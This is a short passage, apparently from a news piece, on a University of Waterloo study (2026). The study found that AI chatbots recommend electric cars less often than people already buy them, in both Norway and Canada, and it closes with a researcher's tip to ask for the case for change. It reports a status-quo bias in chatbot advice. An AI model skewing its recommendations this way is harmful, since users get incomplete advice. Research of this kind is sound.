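The same study found that the models recommended electric cars more often to people in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to people in Canada. But University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that in both countries the models recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were already buying them. The researchers found no strong sign of the same preference in advice about recipes or home heating.

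Wynes suggests that users ask a chatbot to make the case for doing something new. Current models will usually argue for a side when asked, so this should work for people who know to ask.
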